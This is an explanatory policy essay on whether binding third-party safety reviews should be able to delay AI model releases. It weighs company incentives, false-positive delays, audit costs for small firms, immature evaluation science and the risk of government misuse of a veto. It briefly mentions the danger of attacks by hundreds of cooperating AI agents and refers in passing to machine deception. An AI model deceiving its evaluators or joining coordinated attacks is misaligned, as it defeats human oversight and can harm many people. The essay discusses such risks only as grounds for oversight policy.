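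### Should a bad finding be able to stop a release?

The main argument for binding consequences is that a company has the strongest reason to ignore the most important findings. A developer might voluntarily delay a minor update because it would lose little, but if it delayed its most capable model, it could lose customers and its lead over competitors. The executives who would have to accept that loss usually make the decision.

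A rule that covers every developer would also weaken an important excuse for not pausing. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally partly because it thought less careful companies would set the pace while it waited. If every developer had to stop after a serious finding, none would lose ground to a domestic competitor. Foreign competitors would still be a problem. Kupor argued in October that slowing down at home would not stop adversaries from advancing. That is a good argument against a long industry-wide pause, but a weaker one against holding a single model for two weeks while its developer repairs a filter.

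Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, so making their findings binding would delay some safe models. Suppose five of every 100 releases are seriously unsafe, and reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. They would stop four of the five unsafe models and nine or ten safe ones, so about 70% of the delays would be mistakes. This could still be worthwhile if each delay is short and an unsafe release could kill thousands of people, but it would be much harder to defend if every flagged model waited a year. A short automatic delay followed by a second opinion therefore seems better than a ban based on one review.

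A common fear is that compulsory reviews will become box-ticking. A company facing a legal penalty may write controls that are easy to pass, and a reviewer facing a lawsuit may prefer a standard checklist to a difficult judgement. Brundage and colleagues list this among the most urgent problems to solve. They would let auditors define their own criteria and change the scope when new issues emerge. This makes reviews harder to game but their results less predictable, and companies can reasonably complain if they cannot tell in advance what would stop a release. One solution is to set the consequences in law and let the reviewer choose the tests, with a right of appeal.

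Audits are a heavier burden for small firms because some costs, such as negotiating terms and involving lawyers, do not shrink with the size of the company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 6% to 12% of revenue for a developer with $5 million in revenue and about 0.1% for one with $500 million. AI Central argues that the companies behind the White House accord already have the teams and committees it calls for, so turning the accord into law would mainly burden their smaller competitors.

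This is a good reason to exempt small developers, but not all developers. SB 53 already reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. The exemption should depend partly on what a model can do, because a small company could still release a dangerous one. A public fund could pay to review such a model.

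The hardest objection is that the science isn't ready. A law that banned releasing any model with a time horizon above 40 hours would have been useless for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR's estimates fell on both sides of that limit. Rules written in 2024, when testers mostly asked models questions about biology and chemistry, would not have covered the danger of attacks by hundreds of cooperating agents. A fixed rule can also do harm if companies spend money on passing an outdated test.

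Lawmakers can require some things without settling how to measure a model's abilities. They can require a developer to give reviewers access to the version it plans to release, let them publish their disagreements, show bad results to its board, and wait for a retest after a serious failure. Checking whether it did so doesn't require a theory of machine deception. Numerical thresholds are riskier to put into law, and a standards body that can revise them every few months would handle them better than a legislature.

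Binding power could also be misused. Mowshowitz worries that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as leverage against a company for unrelated reasons. Requiring written reasons, limiting each delay to a set number of days and letting a court review the decision would reduce this danger. The court could ask whether the reviewer had found a serious, specific problem and whether the developer had shown that it was fixed. It would not have to demand proof of an imminent catastrophe, as Anthropic's bill would.

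Governments can attach weaker consequences in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits of AI systems that governments buy, especially for health and defence. They also want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to make developers that sell to the state carry specific cover for those risks. A developer could still release a model after a bad review, but it might lose a public contract or pay more for insurance. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, as the backstop for the other rules. Liability gives a company a reason to listen to its reviewers. However, courts can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.
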